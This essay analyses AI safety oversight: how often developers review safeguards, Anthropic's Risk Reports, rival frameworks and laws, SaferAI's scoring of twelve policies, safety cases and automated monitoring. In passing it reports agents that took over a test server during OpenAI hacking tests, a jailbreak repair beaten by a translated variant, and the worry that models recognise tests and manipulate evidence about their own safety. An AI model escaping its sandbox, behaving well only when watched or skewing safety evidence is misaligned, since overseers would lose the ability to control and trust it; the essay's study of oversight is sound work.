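A yearly review would therefore examine systems that can handle tasks eight times as long as the systems in the previous review could. Safeguards that were adequate for two-hour tasks would have to work for 16-hour tasks.

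The time it takes to write a review adds to the delay before a change is reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report, a public account of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models and practices as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a safeguard weakens the day after that date and the next report comes out six months after the last, nearly seven months can pass before the change has to appear in a report, though staff may learn of it sooner.

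These figures assume that a review always finds the flaw. If each review independently has a probability *p* of finding it, the average wait is:

interval × (1/*p* − 1/2)

If reviews take place every three months and each finds half of the existing flaws, a flaw goes undiscovered for an average of 3 × (2 − 0.5) = 4.5 months. The average is the same for six-monthly reviews that each find 80%, at 6 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 4.5 months. Halving the frequency therefore doesn't increase the average delay if staff use the extra time to search much more thoroughly.

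Anthropic made roughly this choice in 2024. It finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months. The company said the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of improving their methods. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so the results may have understated what the models could do. The extension was defensible if the tests became much better. However, the formula assumes that each review has a fresh chance of success. If staff repeat the same flawed test, they will probably miss the same problem again.

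### What a review should decide

A review can produce a well-written document and change nothing. One way to prevent this is to decide beforehand what action each kind of result will lead to. The table applies this to a response team's work.

| What staff examine | What they look for | What a bad result should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Open findings | Reports that nobody has repaired | An owner and a deadline, or a named executive's written acceptance of the risk |
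| Old severity ratings | Jailbreaks that now provide more or less than today's other tools | A new rating and a new place in the queue |
| Past repairs | Stored attacks, or variants of them, that work again | A reopened case, with temporary blocks until the new repair is ready |
| Capability tests | Dangerous tasks that the model can now do with current tools and prompts | Stronger safeguards or narrower access before normal use continues |
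| Response times | Severe cases that stayed open longer than the developer's own limit | More staff, or tighter access until the team can meet the limit |

In the pathogen jailbreak case, the repair may still stop the researcher's 60 original attempts but fail against a Portuguese version. The model may also have gained a search tool, so a successful attempt now produces a better answer. A team that checked for only one of these problems would not be alarmed, but reviewers who see both should raise the severity rating and reopen the case.

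The review is also a good time to score the zero-rated findings together. Reviewers should also count the actions that earlier reviews required but nobody took.

Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report must describe the main threats, the evidence about what each model can do, the safeguards and how well they work. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The company must list noteworthy departures, even temporary ones, from the practices it described last time, and reconsider decisions to use risky models internally between reports. The last requirement is valuable because it makes staff judge old decisions with newer information.

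The list of required contents doesn't include the number of unrepaired jailbreaks or how long each repair took. Anthropic could report both when it discusses how well its safeguards work, but readers can't be sure it will. Adding them would take little work and would let outsiders compare the figures from one report to the next.

### What companies and laws require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety policies of twelve developers. Nine of the policies specified when or how often to test models for dangerous capabilities. All twelve provided for changes to the policy itself.

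The table shows five sets of rules. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries describe the frameworks that METR examined in December 2025.

| Rules | When a review happens | Who reviews | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Every 3–6 months; on release of a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks | Chief executive and a risk officer; outsiders in some cases | A public judgement of risks against benefits; delay in limited cases |
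| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | When a model reaches a High or Critical capability level | An internal safety group, which reports to executives and a board committee | No release at High, and safeguards during development at Critical, until the risk is low enough |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | When a model reaches an alert threshold | Internal councils | A response plan, which the councils must approve |
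| EU code of practice | At least every 6 months for a company's most capable models; after material changes or serious incidents | The company, with independent evaluators unless an exception applies | The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | At least yearly, for the company's framework | The company | Fines of up to $1 million for violating its own framework |

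OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely heavily on thresholds. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) describes the internal bodies that take part when a model reaches one. Relying on thresholds concentrates effort on the most dangerous models, but it gives less protection when a model's safeguards get worse while the model stays below the threshold.

In May OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on how it follows Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The company says it will update the new document as its processes and the rules change. This is an event trigger that depends on someone at OpenAI deciding that enough has changed.

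The EU code requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a company always has a next threshold to watch for. Without this requirement, a model could pass the highest defined level, and further increases in risk would trigger no response.

Outside review is the weakest part of most of these rules. Anthropic must send a Risk Report to an outside reviewer if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewer sees an almost complete text and has 30 days to comment publicly. People involved in the review may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, approves the reviewers and can request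 a review at any time.

November's announcement shows how narrow the requirement for external review is. Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold as a company but that Mythos 5.2 had not. Under the policy's wording, a heavily redacted report about Mythos 5.2 would therefore not need an outside reviewer unless the trust asked for one. Anthropic may well arrange one anyway, since its plans for this threshold include external review.

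About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether its decisions were right, so a company that published every report on time could get a good result even if it had misjudged its most dangerous model.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. An AI reviewer can read a long report quickly and may find errors. But Claude is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer when the report is about Claude, and Anthropic warns in its policy that very capable systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

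### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, writing for SaferAI, studied what the twelve developers' frameworks commit them to. They drew 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They scored each company on every criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and supported each score with a quotation and a reason.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

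| Area | Median score | Score with every best existing commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The large gap in governance suggests that companies could improve quickly there, since at least one competitor has already made most of the commitments. Risk analysis looks harder to improve. Even the best existing commitments add up to only 28%, perhaps because nobody has worked out the methods yet.

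Several of the lowest scores concern problems that checkpoints should catch. Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on fixed categories such as biological weapons and hacking. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic had documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, so a reviewer who found that risk had risen since the last review would often have no agreed limit to compare it with.

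The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Scoring also required subjective judgement, and the benchmark came from earlier work led by one of the study's authors. A different group might score Anthropic well above or below 34%. These limitations cast much less doubt on the finding that most frameworks contain almost nothing on unknown risks.

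The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. In it, Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports, which should raise its score, and dropped its promise to meet certain safety standards regardless of what its competitors did, which should lower it.

### A safety case before training continues

Training normally continues after a review unless someone finds a problem. A company could instead stop training at each review unless someone shows that it is safe to continue. This is usually shown with a safety case, like the one Clymer and colleagues wrote for an imaginary company. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy.

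Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that a safety case for an advanced model can rest on: the model cannot cause the harm, the safeguards would prevent it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Applying these arguments to training means asking for them earlier, when staff know less about what the model will be able to do.

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, after repairing the server that its agents had taken over. A safety-case rule would have required someone to argue in writing that the agents couldn't get out or wouldn't try. The repairs supported the first claim only for routes that engineers knew about, and the messages that staff had seen in May were evidence against the second. An honest author would have struggled to make this case, which is a good reason not to restart the tests.

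Anthropic has made a limited promise to delay AI development. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold for automating research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as long as necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

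Neither promise applies in the more likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic's reason is that if only the careful companies stopped, the careless ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument against stopping alone for long, but a weaker one against a short delay to answer a specific question. Anthropic seems to accept this in practice. In November it postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks and paused general releases of new advanced models. Amodei described the postponement as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger, and called delays in launching models costly.

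A safety case also needs a reviewer with the power to reject it. The developer has a reason to be lenient with itself, as it does with severity ratings. An outside body would need access to the training records and enough staff to keep up with several companies. If reviewing a case takes two months and training lasts three, reviewers will either delay the companies' work or approve cases they don't understand.

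### Can a company just change the rules?

Anthropic published the new version of its policy on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July. Some changes strengthened outside control, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to request reviews and approve reviewers. Others weakened oversight. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with normal clearance and promised to show it to at least 200 employees instead.

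In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The new policy also includes a roadmap of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company explicitly doesn't treat them as hard commitments. On this view, Anthropic is asking readers to trust it, and the policy adds little to that trust.

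The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, partly by arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. The trouble with the three-month tests makes this believable. A rule that nobody may change will eventually force staff to do pointless work, and people writing AI policies in 2023 could not have foreseen what a review in 2026 would need to cover.

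Protection against quiet changes is therefore more useful. Anthropic keeps a public log of what it changed and why, which lets critics distinguish a correction from a weakened commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. But a $1 million penalty means little to a company that investors value at more than $1 trillion, and Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

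The body that oversees the rules can change too. Anthropic's trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Getting all seven founders to agree would not be easy, but each holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, so a long delay could cost them a great deal of money.

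### Constant monitoring and fixed dates

A developer could test its safeguards every night instead of every six months. A flaw that the test can find would then go undetected for half a day on average. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. For familiar kinds of problems, checks like these are clearly better than waiting for a scheduled review, and they leave less for that review to cover.

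A monitor doesn't replace the review, because staff have to decide what it should look for and judge its alerts correctly. In June OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue despite an alert. Someone reviewing that decision a week later, who had the messages from May and no test to keep running, might have disagreed. A monitor is also unlikely to show that its alarm level is too high, or that a severity rating from March has become too low.

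Anthropic's August report describes its automated monitoring at length and lists ways its conclusions could be wrong. One is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, running the same test every night will produce many more reassuring results but no better information, so someone has to stop and design a different test.
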